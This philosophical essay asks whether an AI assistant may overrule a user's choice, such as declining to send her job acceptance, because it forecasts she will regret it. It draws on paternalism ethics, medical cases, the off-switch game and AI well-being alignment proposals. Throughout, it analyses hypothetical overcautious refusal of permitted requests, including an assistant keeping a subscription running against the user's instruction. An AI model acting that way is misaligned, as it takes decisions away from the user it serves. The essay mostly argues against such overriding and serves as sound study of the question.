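People who have made a similar move before should know more about how it feels. If they choose to move again, that might show they value something about it beyond satisfaction. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to choose well. They prove that some methods work if the person's choices improve over time in specified ways, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

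Experience doesn't always bring that improvement. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a study in which long-term heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those in withdrawal, although all were choosing for the same future situation, which they had been through many times. Biechy and colleagues prove that a learner with strong enough confirmation bias can get stuck on a worse option forever, because she keeps reading its failures as successes. Most of the volunteers who had just sat through both cold-water trials also chose the one with more pain.

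Experienced choosers may be more useful for estimating how much values vary than for judging any one person. Suppose researchers found people who correctly expected a move to lower their satisfaction by 0.4 points. If v is equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1, 30% of them should still want to go. If the range is −2 to 2, 40% should. Researchers would need a few hundred people to tell these ranges apart, and the difference decides whether overriding the woman helps or harms her on average. The ranges are easier to tell apart when the expected loss is larger. If people correctly expected to lose 1.5 points, none would still want to go under the narrower range, compared with one in eight under the wider one.

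The researchers would have to choose carefully whom to ask. People who hated their first move seldom consider a second, so those who do probably care more than most about what moving offers. An assistant that took its range for v from them would override too rarely, and it would override too often if it took the range from people who had never wanted to leave home.

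## Does expected regret entitle anyone to overrule a choice?

Suppose the assistant has overcome these difficulties and knows that the woman will regret moving, and that if it refuses to send her acceptance, she will be glad a year from now. Forecasts of strong regret are often too high, because people blame themselves less than they expect to, but suppose this one is right. A defender of overriding must still show that a correct forecast permits the assistant to refuse.

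### Approval after the fact

One answer is that the woman herself will later give permission. Gerald Dworkin used this idea in his essay *Paternalism* to explain why parents may restrict their children. He called parental paternalism a "wager" that the child will come to see the wisdom of the restrictions, and he called this later agreement "future-oriented consent".

For adults, Dworkin relied on agreements made in advance instead of the wager. Before he hears the Sirens, Odysseus orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any pleas for release, so they may keep him tied when he begs. Dworkin thought rational people would also agree to some protective laws, as "social insurance policies" against their own ignorance and weakness. The woman's assistant could appeal to an earlier instruction if she had told it never to let her accept a job during a bad week, but she has not.

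Rosemary Carter extended the idea to adults. In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), she bases the justification of paternalism on actual consent, given before or after the interference. According to Donald Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), she also accepts cases where a person would consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information. In her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), Carter had written that later consent does not justify an interference if someone obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or if it rests on missing information or a logical error.

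On this view, the woman's later approval would justify the assistant's interference. The assistant would not be imposing its own idea of a good life, because her judgement would decide whether it had acted rightly. A good enough model could also predict whether she would approve, and so whether interference is justified.

Van De Veer later objected that this makes right and wrong depend on luck, since lightning might kill the person before she can approve. Eric Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, answers that prior consent has the same weakness, since someone might trick a surgeon into believing a patient has agreed to an operation. Bad luck can undermine either kind of consent if we judge the surgeon by the facts, but neither kind if we judge her by what she reasonably expected.

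Chwang's answer is fair, but it doesn't help the assistant much. If permission depends on reasonable expectation, the assistant's only permission is its own confidence in its forecast. Unlike the surgeon, who believes that her patient has said yes, the assistant knows that the woman has said no.

Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. In his example, hoodlums knock a traveller out, so he misses a plane that later explodes. The traveller is very glad he missed it, but he can still think the hoodlums wronged him and demand compensation. For Chwang, consenting to something means not minding it, that is, giving up any claim to complain about it. The assistant would therefore have to forecast that the woman won't mind its refusal, which is different from forecasting that she will be content at home.

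Suppose the AI could also forecast that the woman, who objects today, would consent next year. Someone would have to decide which opinion counts. Chwang thinks an intervener should consider both, and reports a suggestion by the philosopher Joel Feinberg that the more voluntary decision should prevail, with ties perhaps going to the earlier one. The woman is calm and competent and has had time to think. Nothing suggests that next year's opinion will be more voluntary, so by Feinberg's rule today's should stand.

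Chwang accepts that later consent does not excuse sex with someone who refused at the time, but thinks sex needs special rules. His contrasting example is backing out of a sale of Beatles albums. Choosing where to live and work is less intimate than sex but much more personal than selling records.

The assistant would also have to keep refusing if she asked again the next morning. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* holds that if a person whose decisions are impaired condemns an interference, the first interference may still have been justified but any further one would be wrong. The woman's judgement is not impaired, so the assistant has even less excuse for refusing twice.

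### Approval that the interference produces

A mad scientist could brainwash people into approving of whatever he did to them. Carter's exception for warped preferences covers this case, and Chwang adds that brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning. But ordinary parents also instil the values that later lead their children to approve of their upbringing, and few people think this makes the approval worthless. Chwang concludes that interference can produce approval legitimately or illegitimately, and admits that he leaves the difference "nebulous".

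Adaptation is harder to classify than brainwashing or upbringing. If the assistant keeps the woman at home, nobody tampers with her mind. She finds reasons to like where she is, as the students in Gilbert and Ebert's experiment did with posters they could not exchange. She may do this through her own reasoning, so her approval would probably count as legitimate under Chwang's test. But she might never have looked for those reasons if the assistant had let her leave.

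A better test is whether she would also have approved of the opposite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has an 80% chance of being glad in a year if the assistant refuses to send her acceptance, and a 75% chance if it sends it. Refusing improves her chance by only 5 percentage points, because most of the 80% reflects her ability to come to terms with whatever happens. An assistant that considered only how likely she was to be glad after being overruled could justify refusing almost anything, and could equally justify accepting jobs she had told it to turn down.

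### Why she would be glad

People often decide by asking which choice they will be glad they made. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) asks when this works. She had to choose between seeing a film and working on an unfinished paper, and she chose to work because she would be glad the next day that she had. That seems sensible, as does choosing a job with less pay and more time for one's family for the same reason.

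Harman then imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love the child and be glad that he exists. By the same reasoning, she should conceive now, which is plainly a bad conclusion. Yet Harman thinks the girl's later gladness would be entirely reasonable, even if she came to see that her life would have gone much better had she waited.

In Harman's other main example, which is more controversial, the parents of a deaf baby can choose a cochlear implant, a surgical device that would enable him to hear. They know that if they decline it, they will love the deaf adult he becomes and will not wish him different. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because she believes deafness limits a life more than it adds to it. Many deaf advocates reject that belief, but her objection to the argument from future gladness needs only the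 weaker claim that this gladness does not oblige the parents to decline.

The reasoning seems to rely on a principle that she calls Reflection for Desires. If a person reasonably expects that they will later reasonably prefer something, and that they will be no worse informed or worse at judging value by then, they should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change between now and next year. But reasonable preferences can depend on whom a person loves, and that does change. A mother can reasonably prefer that her son exist because she loves him. Before she conceives, there is no son to love, so she does not yet have that reason.

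Choosing whatever one will be gladdest about doesn't work either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Mary will be intensely glad if she has the child, and more mildly glad of having been prudent if she doesn't. She should not have the child, even though she would be gladder if she did.

Harman concludes that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually a good reason to think it right, though other facts can defeat that reason. She would be glad she worked on the paper instead of seeing the film because working on it really was better. The reason fails if the gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. It also fails if the gladness would come from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

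The assistant would therefore have to know why the woman will be glad she stayed before it could use her gladness as evidence, and a forecast of 7 out of 10 doesn't show the reason. If she will be glad because she has good friends at home and would have been lonely elsewhere, that counts in favour of staying. If she will be glad because in the spring she meets a man she can't imagine living without, that counts for much less, since she might have met someone in the other city too.

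A defender could answer that this forecast covers both options, since the woman will be glad if she stays and will regret it if she goes. Harman considers a principle that people should do whatever they will be glad of doing and would regret not doing, and none of her examples refutes it. The principle would be false if someone could reasonably regret a choice that was best, but she leaves open whether that can happen.

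But Harman uses "regret" to mean wishing, all things considered, that one had chosen differently, whereas psychologists usually measure a feeling. The woman could feel regret on lonely evenings and still be glad, on balance, that she went, and a forecast of the feeling would not capture that overall judgment. The principle is also about what she herself should choose, so it gives the assistant no right to choose for her.

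### Experiences that change what a person values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't forecast what some experiences will be like for them. A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, and it changes her core preferences. Becoming a parent is the standard example. A childless woman can't know what it will be like for her, and if she has a child she may come to value different things. Paul concludes that she can't decide in the usual way, by imagining each future and choosing the one she expects to be best to live through.

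If Paul is right, we might expect people to forecast their feelings less accurately when an experience is transformative. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested this using the 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had pooled. They kept those that asked about happiness in general and sorted them by whether the experience was transformative, like a serious disease, or ordinary, like a football game. The average size of the errors, regardless of direction, was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for ordinary ones.

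The two averages are strikingly close, but only four of the studies, with 926 participants, concerned transformative experiences. The other 44 had 4,104 participants. Mathony and Messerli report that the averages are statistically equivalent, but their test seems to count thousands of participants as separate observations instead of comparing 48 studies. Four studies are too few to estimate an average that precisely. The result is still some evidence against the idea that people are especially bad at forecasting transformative experiences. It doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate in general, since an error of 0.7 is fairly large.

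Happiness ratings also can't test the other half of Paul's argument, because a woman might correctly predict that she will rate her happiness at 7 as a parent without foreseeing what she will care about by then. Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. The woman with the job offer may be doing something similar if she wants to find out how good she is at the work.

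Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that even if parenthood is transformative, a woman can choose rationally by relying on what others tell her about its value. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their own children exist. An assistant that learned from parents' reports would face the same objection.

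Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, asks whether AI could solve Paul's problem, assuming the system has no biases and draws correct conclusions from the available data. One candidate is a "personalized patient preference predictor", which would use a patient's emails, her social media posts and data on other people to predict which treatment she would want. The bioethicists who proposed it meant it for patients who cannot decide for themselves. But Villiger notes that Schwan (2024) thinks it might help justify overruling patients who can, if their decisions conflict badly enough with their deeper commitments.

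Villiger doubts that such a system would be predicting a person's own values. Suppose it has data on how often a woman watches videos of babies. To forecast how she would value parenthood, it needs a generalisation based on other people's values, such as that people who watch more of these videos value parenthood more. It could instead generalise from her own past, but she has never been a parent, so the forecast would rest on her values about something else.

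This objection is weaker than it looks. A doctor's forecast that a drug will make a patient drowsy is also based on other people's reactions, and the patient has good reason to believe it. Villiger considers the reply that only accuracy matters, and answers that even with an accurate forecast, someone would have to decide how to weigh a person's present values against her later ones if an experience changes what she values.

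Suppose that moving would change what the woman values and staying would not. The scores are invented.

| | Moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| By the values she has now | 4 | 6 |
| By the values she would have after moving | 9 | 5 |

If her present values get weight w and her later values get 1 − w, moving is better when

4w + 9(1 − w) > 6w + 5(1 − w)

which simplifies to w < 2/3. She should move if her present values deserve less than two thirds of the weight, and stay if they deserve more. An assistant could forecast all four scores perfectly and still not know what w should be. The example even assumes that the two rows use the same scale, and Villiger doubts that anyone could establish a common scale for different people's values. The same doubt applies to one person before and after she changes.

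He also discusses choices between options that the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par". Becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher, for example, may be so different that neither is better, but they are not equally good either. Chang thinks a person can then make one of them better for herself by committing to it. If the woman's two lives are on a par, her decision to go creates part of her reason for going, and a forecast made before she decided would omit that part.

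### Who settles the matter

Some philosophers think the assistant's argument would fail even with better forecasts, because the woman's authority over her life does not depend on her forecasting well. Seana Shiffrin (2000) argues in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* that someone acts paternalistically when she substitutes her judgement for another person's, on a matter properly under that person's control, because she thinks her own judgement is better. Omissions can count, so an assistant that won't send a letter can be as paternalistic as one that sends the wrong letter. On this view, the assistant can't defend its refusal by citing its superior forecast, because acting on that supposed superiority is what makes the refusal insulting.

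In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), Daniel Groll distinguishes two ways a person's decision can prevail. It might outweigh everything else, including her own good, or it might settle the matter, so that nobody else is entitled to weigh it against her good. Groll thinks a competent adult's decisions about her own affairs should prevail in the second way. If she wants her front door painted an ugly green, the painter can tell her it will look awful. But if she insists, he should not weigh her wish against the ugliness.

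The distinction matters even when the assistant does as she asks. Suppose it calculates a 36% chance that overriding her would be right and sends her acceptance only because that chance is too low. With a better forecast tomorrow, it might refuse. For Groll, the assistant has already gone wrong by treating her decision as one input among several.

Dworkin reads part of Mill's objection to paternalism as the claim that being able to choose is good whether or not one chooses wisely, so that part does not depend on who knows more. Dworkin thinks this still permits some paternalism, because people can choose to protect themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

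A defender of overriding can object that a decision has authority only if the person understands it. Someone who thinks she has agreed to have a tooth out has not consented to jaw surgery, and perhaps someone who thinks a move will make her happy has not really chosen the move she will get. But a surgeon who discovers a misunderstanding explains the operation and asks again. If the patient understands the forecast and still disagrees with it, the surgeon must accept her answer. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes Feinberg as opposing the use of criminal law to protect people from their own "sufficiently voluntary" choices. As with Bernheim and Rangel's suspect choices, an ordinary misprediction can't be enough to make a choice fail that test, or few important choices would pass it.

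### Conly's case for coercion

Sarah Conly thinks all of this overrates choice. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people so often misjudge how to reach their own goals that the law should sometimes force them to do better. She would ban cigarettes, for example. She does not think this is disrespectful, because respecting people means treating them as they are, including their tendency to make these mistakes. She also considers open coercion more honest than nudges, which exploit the biases behind those mistakes.

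Conly sets four conditions for a paternalistic law. The law must stop people from doing something contrary to their own long-term goals. It must also work, do more good than harm, and be the most efficient way of achieving its aim. The first condition makes her a means paternalist, like Sunstein, though a much stricter one.

Smoking fits these conditions fairly well. Nearly everyone wants to live a long and healthy life, the harm is enormous, and a great many smokers wish they had never started. The woman's move does not fit them, because nobody has shown that it conflicts with her long-term goals, and she may consider it worth losing one point of satisfaction. Legislators must also defend a smoking ban in public, and voters can vote them out. Conly's argument is for laws of that kind, so it gives little support to an assistant acting on a private forecast about one person.

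Conly does have an answer to Groll, though. If a decision settles a matter even when it is badly mistaken, others must stand by while someone ruins her life over an error she would be horrified to discover. Groll's view lets them argue with her for as long as she will listen, but not stop her. Conly counts the loss of choice as a harm that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Two kinds of medical decision challenge both views more than a job offer does.

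### Young adults who ask for sterilisation

Doctors sometimes refuse to sterilise young adults, especially those without children, on the ground that they will regret it. The best-known evidence comes from the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization, which followed 11,232 women who had the operation between 1978 and 1987. *Poststerilization Regret* (Hillis et al., 1999) estimated that within 14 years about 20% of those who were 30 or younger at the time would express regret, compared with about 6% of those older.

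A 20% chance of regretting something permanent is high, and a doctor who ignored it would be careless. But if 100 young women ask for the operation and the doctor refuses them all, she spares 20 of them regret and blocks 80 who would not have regretted it.

Someone who judges only by consequences could still defend her. Let p be the share who would regret the operation, r the harm to each of them, and c the harm of refusing someone who would not have regretted it. Refusing everyone does more good than harm if

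p × r > (1 − p) × c

If the probability of regret, p, is 0.2, refusing the operation does less expected harm only if a regretted operation is more than four times as harmful as an unwanted refusal. It might be if a refused patient can use reliable contraception and ask again in five years, but it might not be if the contraception makes her ill, or if it fails and she becomes pregnant.

Later survey data suggest a higher threshold. Danvers and Evans (2022) analysed a national survey from 2015 to 2019 and found that about 13% of women who had the operation between the ages of 21 and 30 regretted it. At that rate, r would have to be nearly seven times c. But the two figures measure different things. Researchers in the older study questioned women repeatedly and counted anyone who expressed regret at any point, including those who later changed their minds, while women answered the survey only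 once.

Neither figure shows how the same women would have felt if a doctor had turned them away. Later approval is especially misleading here. Suppose a doctor refuses a woman of 25 who then has a child at 30. She will very probably love the child and be glad that he exists. Carter's view might justify the refusal. But by Harman's reasoning, her gladness comes from an attachment that did not exist when she asked, so it can't show that the doctor was right. A doctor who judged her refusals by how former patients felt about their children would conclude that she should refuse nearly everyone.

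If an AI system could forecast regret well enough to identify a group in which 60% would regret the operation, refusing it to them would block only two women for every three it protected, and r would need to be only two thirds of c. Conly would still ask whether the operation conflicted with each woman's own goals, and whether good counselling would achieve as much as refusal. Groll would say that the figure should be discussed with the patient, but that the decision remains hers whether the figure is 60% or 20%. His view seems right here, because patients can understand a risk of regret and still accept it, as people do when they marry.

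### Patients who fear disability

Other patients refuse life-saving treatment because they expect to be miserable with the disability that follows. Immune neglect and focalism make this irreversible choice more likely, and a mistake can be fatal. If any forecasting error justifies overruling a competent adult, this one should.

The evidence that people underestimate life with illness is fairly strong. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis and colleagues (2005) had 49 patients on regular dialysis for kidney failure and 49 similar healthy people report their moods on handheld computers for a week. The two groups' moods were about the same, although healthy people expected life on dialysis to feel much worse. But Lucas (2007) tracked people in Germany and Britain before and after they became disabled, and found lasting falls in life satisfaction. The results may differ partly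 because the studies measured different things, since someone can have good daily moods and still be less satisfied with life. Disabilities also vary, and a patient facing paralysis can't learn much from people who spend a few hours a week on dialysis.

Jodi Halpern and Robert Arnold (2008) discuss these patients in *Affective Forecasting: An Unrecognized Challenge in Making Serious Health Decisions*. They identify three mistakes: focalism, immune neglect, and a failure to foresee that one's values may shift. They want doctors to recognise these mistakes and help patients correct them. A doctor might ask a patient to describe an ordinary day after the operation or to recall how he got through an earlier loss, or might introduce him to someone who has lived with the same disability for a few years.

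This help works well for the first two mistakes, which a patient can correct by his own standards, but the third is different. A climber who would rather die than lose his legs may be told, correctly, that in three years he will care less about climbing and more about his family. This might reassure him, or it might give him a further reason to refuse, because he doesn't want to become that person. There is no easy answer to that objection, because it raises Paul's problem of how to weigh present values against future ones.

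Halpern and Arnold also point out that researchers had not directly studied how accurately patients predict their well-being after a serious decline in health, or how those predictions affect their decisions. A doctor who overruled a patient on this evidence would be relying on Mill's general presumptions. She has a much better case for delay, because pain, shock and new disability can distort a patient's view of the coming years, and a few weeks of treatment may let him decide in a calmer state. But the delay has to end, because a doctor who keeps extending it until the patient agrees has overruled him.

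In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas burned Dax Cowart over most of his body and left him blind. He repeatedly asked his doctors to stop the agonising treatment and let him die. A psychiatrist found him competent, but the doctors continued treating him for more than a year. Cowart survived, became a lawyer, married, and said that he was happy. Anyone who had predicted this at his bedside would have forecast his future better than he did. Yet he insisted for the rest of his life that the doctors should have let him refuse treatment.

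## What should an assistant do when its forecast and the request conflict?

Even developers who think the user should make the final decision must choose what the assistant does before she makes it. Computer scientists have studied a simple version of this problem, in which a machine either acts on its own estimate of what is good for a person or lets the person decide.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims only to benefit a person but is uncertain what would benefit her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

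If the woman always allows good actions and blocks bad ones, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. This holds even when the robot is highly confident, because her decision can only add information. But a robot that is certain what is good for her has reason to wait only if she never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which should not give him an off switch. Anyone who argues for overriding the woman is treating her like that toddler, at least where her future feelings are concerned.

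Suppose the action in question is refusing to send her acceptance. Compared with sending it, refusing is worth +1 to her if staying is better and −1 if going is better. Let p be the probability that staying is better, before the assistant takes her request into account. Let q be the probability that she judges correctly, whichever option is better. If the assistant refuses without consulting her, the expected value is

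refusing = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If it leaves the decision to her, she gains 1 when staying is better and she sees that it is. She loses 1 when going is better and she wrongly decides to stay. Whenever she goes, the value is 0. So

deferring = pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1

When p is at least one half, deferring is better if q is greater than p, and the two options are equally good if q equals p.

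| p | q | Refusing | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A more confident assistant therefore has less reason to defer. Asking her first doesn't change this. If p is 0.9 and she says she wants to go, the probability that staying is better falls only to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, so an assistant that followed the calculation would still refuse to send the letter. If p is 0.7, the same answer lowers the probability to about 0.37, and the assistant should send it.

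The calculation is only as good as the assistant's estimate of its own accuracy. Suppose the assistant puts p at 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time when it is that confident. It expects to gain 0.8 by refusing but gains 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 it would have gained by deferring. Since nobody seems to have tested an assistant's forecasts of a person's feelings against that person's own forecasts, a developer has little basis for choosing either p or q.

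An assistant can also have too little confidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot will keep asking for permission and be too inefficient to be useful. The woman would soon give up on an assistant that asked her to confirm every email.

### What the assistant's model leaves out

In this calculation, "better" has to cover everything the woman cares about. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that she would be more satisfied at home, but only 60% sure that she would be better off there overall, because it doesn't know how much she wants to test herself at the new work. If q is 0.8, the assistant would refuse based on the first figure but defer based on the second. She is probably also more accurate on this broader question, since she knows more about what she values than about how she will feel next year.

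Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied what happens when a robot's model of a person is wrong. In their model, the person gives a series of orders, and the robot uses them to estimate how much weight she gives to each feature of her options. It then does whatever scores highest:

value of an option = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

If the robot has a correct model and uses the best method of estimating the weights, it does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. It has more to gain from disobeying an error-prone person, but it also takes longer to learn what she wants, because her orders are less reliable evidence. This slower learning is a problem for rare decisions like the woman's.

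In simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the features a person cared about disobeyed her more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features in their models were more obedient than necessary, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A developer should therefore include too many possible motives in an assistant's model of a person rather than too few. An assistant whose model omits curiosity or a partner's wishes will treat choices made for those reasons as mistakes.

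Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks how often some weighting of the features in its model would make the first order it receives the best choice. Suppose a user has three job offers, with forecast satisfaction of 5, 6 and 7, and picks the 6. If satisfaction is the only feature in the model, no weight makes that choice the best one, because a positive weight favours the 7 and a negative weight favours the 5. If the model often fails this check, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. In simulations where the model lacked features, a robot that ran this check during its first ten orders did better than one that didn't.

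A defender of overriding might instead read the user's choice of the 6 as evidence that she had mispredicted her feelings. Milli and colleagues' robot treats repeated surprises as evidence against its own model, which is the safer assumption while models of people remain crude. But their simulated people make random errors, while people who mispredict their feelings tend to err in the same direction each time. An assistant that expected only random errors would probably mistake a consistent error for something the user values and obey when it shouldn't.

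Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Groll would reject the whole calculation because he thinks the woman's decision settles the matter.

### Steering and its critics

An assistant could also steer people and leave the final choice to them. Sunstein (2025) argues in *Brave New World?* that AI "choice engines" could help people overcome missing information and behavioural biases while preserving their autonomy. A choice engine uses some information about a person and her preferences to recommend what to choose. It might show a car buyer that spending $800 more on a fuel-efficient model would save her $8,000 over ten years.

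In a 2024 draft of the article, Sunstein distinguishes mildly, moderately and highly paternalistic engines. For retirement plans, a moderately paternalistic engine might show warnings, ask "are you sure?" and require extra clicks before someone could choose a plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one might forbid every plan except the one it rates best. An assistant that asked the woman twice and then sent her acceptance would be moderately paternalistic. As in his earlier work, Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom.

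He also wants engines to be personal, because general warnings can affect the wrong people. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks can lead people without self-control problems to drink less, but affect people with such problems much less. An assistant that warned every user about the loneliness of moving could similarly deter people who would have done well and barely influence those who would be miserable. Its developer should therefore check which users change their minds after a warning, as well as how many.

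*Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that choice engines can be consistent with liberal ideas of autonomy and dignity. The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people building AI, replied in *Brave New Nudge* that it worries most about engines that work well. It appeals to Mill's view that people develop their judgement by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years can still opt out, but may no longer be able to judge when she should.

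The institute also objects that an engine has to classify some of a person's wishes as preferences and others as biases. If it steers her towards what she would choose without the biases, its designers have helped to decide what she "really" wants. As her later wishes adapt to its recommendations, the engine will seem increasingly accurate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant is right 75% of the time and its user 80% of the time. By the off-switch calculation, the assistant should defer to her. If years of relying on it lower her accuracy to 70%, then by the same calculation it should overrule her, even though it helped cause the decline.

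The evidence for such a decline comes from skills people learn by practice. The institute cites a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments but 17% lower on exams they took without it. A rare decision such as moving to another city is not much like schoolwork, but the worry is more serious for an assistant that guides hundreds of smaller decisions a year.

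Making people choose so that they exercise their judgement can be paternalistic too. Sunstein (2017) points out in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* that people often do not want to choose, and that institutions override their wishes by insisting. If the woman wants a forecast, her assistant should not withhold it to make her use her own judgement. It can still explain the forecast well enough for her to disagree with it.

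### Guidance that the user has asked for

In 2026 two groups of researchers proposed that AI systems should aim at people's long-term good as well as their immediate approval. One group, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, includes staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their paper, *Positive Alignment* (2026), distinguishes "consented guidance", where a user authorises a system to help her act on her own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines or enforces those goals. They compare consented guidance to the help of a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to her.

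They accept that people "routinely misjudge what will make them better off", which is much the same as the second premise of the argument for overriding. But they conclude that AI systems should show their uncertainty, point out trade-offs and invite people to reflect, because cultures and scientists also revise their ideas of a good life.

Laukkonen and colleagues would nevertheless train models to resist, when necessary, short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. If the woman said last year that she wanted to live near her mother, the assistant could remind her. But she may have changed her mind, and moving for a better job is hardly a passing impulse. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open whether an AI system may ever resist a user for the sake of long-term goals she has not stated.

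In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies offer at least one widely available mode, trained and tested for long-term well-being, that users can switch on. The user would also pick a role for the assistant. A "concierge" does what she asks, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with her, and a "coach" challenges her. When the assistant pushes back, it would briefly explain why, and she could overrule it or change the mode.

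Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but repeating it every week could delay an honest assessment for months. A company that collects ratings of single answers would not notice this, so the researchers suggest contacting willing users days or weeks later to ask about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals.

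Their comparisons are less careful than their design, because they group a parent who refuses a child's demands for sweets with a mentor who tells a protégé that an idea is bad. The parent overrides the child, while the mentor only disagrees, as their assistant does. In the woman's case, a concierge would send the acceptance, a collaborator would go over the decision with her first, and a coach would argue with her and then send it if she insisted. They answer the charge of paternalism by pointing to the user's control, but admit that defaults and labels can still steer her.

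Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, ask whether an AI companion should satisfy a user's immediate preferences or challenge them for her long-term benefit. They suggest that it could deliberately make some help less convenient so that people keep their skills, or use evidence and argument to help someone who wants to change her behaviour. They also warn that a long relationship with an AI can change the preferences it is supposed to serve. People accept advice more readily from those they feel close to, so a user who drops a plan after talking to a trusted assistant may not have been persuaded by the arguments against it.

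A conflict between present and future selves differs from a forecasting error. A smoker may know exactly how he will feel at sixty and light a cigarette anyway, because he gives the future too little weight. A woman who asks an assistant for help with a decision about next year may give that year its full weight but be wrong about what it will be like. The smoker might welcome an assistant that made cigarettes harder to order. The woman needs better information, and an assistant would be wrong to treat her request as a lapse of self-control.

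### The developers' own rules

AI companies publish documents that set out how their models should behave. Laukkonen and colleagues describe OpenAI's Model Spec as using a hierarchy to resolve conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, runs to about eighty pages. It relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions and gives weight to helpfulness and ethics alongside safety.

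A ranking of who may give instructions cannot settle the woman's case by itself, because the conflict is between her own request and her own future satisfaction. The assistant also needs a rule for when concern for her well-being may affect how it carries out her request. Laukkonen and colleagues think future versions of such documents should address which aspects of well-being a model supports and how it balances different ideas of a good life.

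Laukkonen and colleagues also describe attempts to involve the public. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec that respondents disagreed with, though it rejected some proposals. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about a thousand people draft principles for a model. Surveys like these could help a company decide, for example, whether assistants should normally delay irreversible requests, but an assistant can't learn from them how much a particular user values her career.

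### Whether users would accept being overruled

Evidence from milder interventions suggests that many people would object to an assistant overriding their requests. Kirk and colleagues cite Fink and others (2024), who found that autonomy is a key factor in whether people accept recommender systems. Anderson and colleagues cite an older theory that heavy-handed guidance makes people resist it. Some people would pay to avoid information meant to help them. Sunstein describes a large sample in which the average person would pay about $1 not to see graphic warnings on sugary drinks, and some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use.

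People can't ignore an assistant's refusal to send their letter the way they can ignore a recommendation or a label. Refusals would presumably annoy them more, though someone who had asked for strict supervision might feel differently. Users could also switch to a more obedient assistant, so overriding would mainly affect people who didn't notice it or couldn't easily leave.

But people's acceptance of an intervention is poor evidence that it helps them. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and others in which people readily followed personal advice from AI, but their well-being did not improve. If the woman gives in when her assistant objects to the move, the company should not count that as a success.

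### Whose satisfaction the company measures

An assistant's developer usually decides what counts as satisfaction, when to measure it and which users to ask, and each decision can favour the developer. Suppose a woman tells her assistant to cancel her subscription to it. The assistant replies that people who cancel usually regret it, and says it will keep the subscription running for her own good. Its reasoning is the same as when it refuses to accept the job, but here the developer's interest is obvious.

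A company's financial interest is harder to see when it profits indirectly. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and customer retention targets reward continued use, even when people would be better off using the product less. If lonely users talk to their assistant more, its developer has a reason not to scrutinize advice that leaves them lonely. Sunstein warns that choice engines could enrol workers in retirement plans with high fees, and in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) he adds that self-interested companies might exploit the biases the engines are meant to correct.

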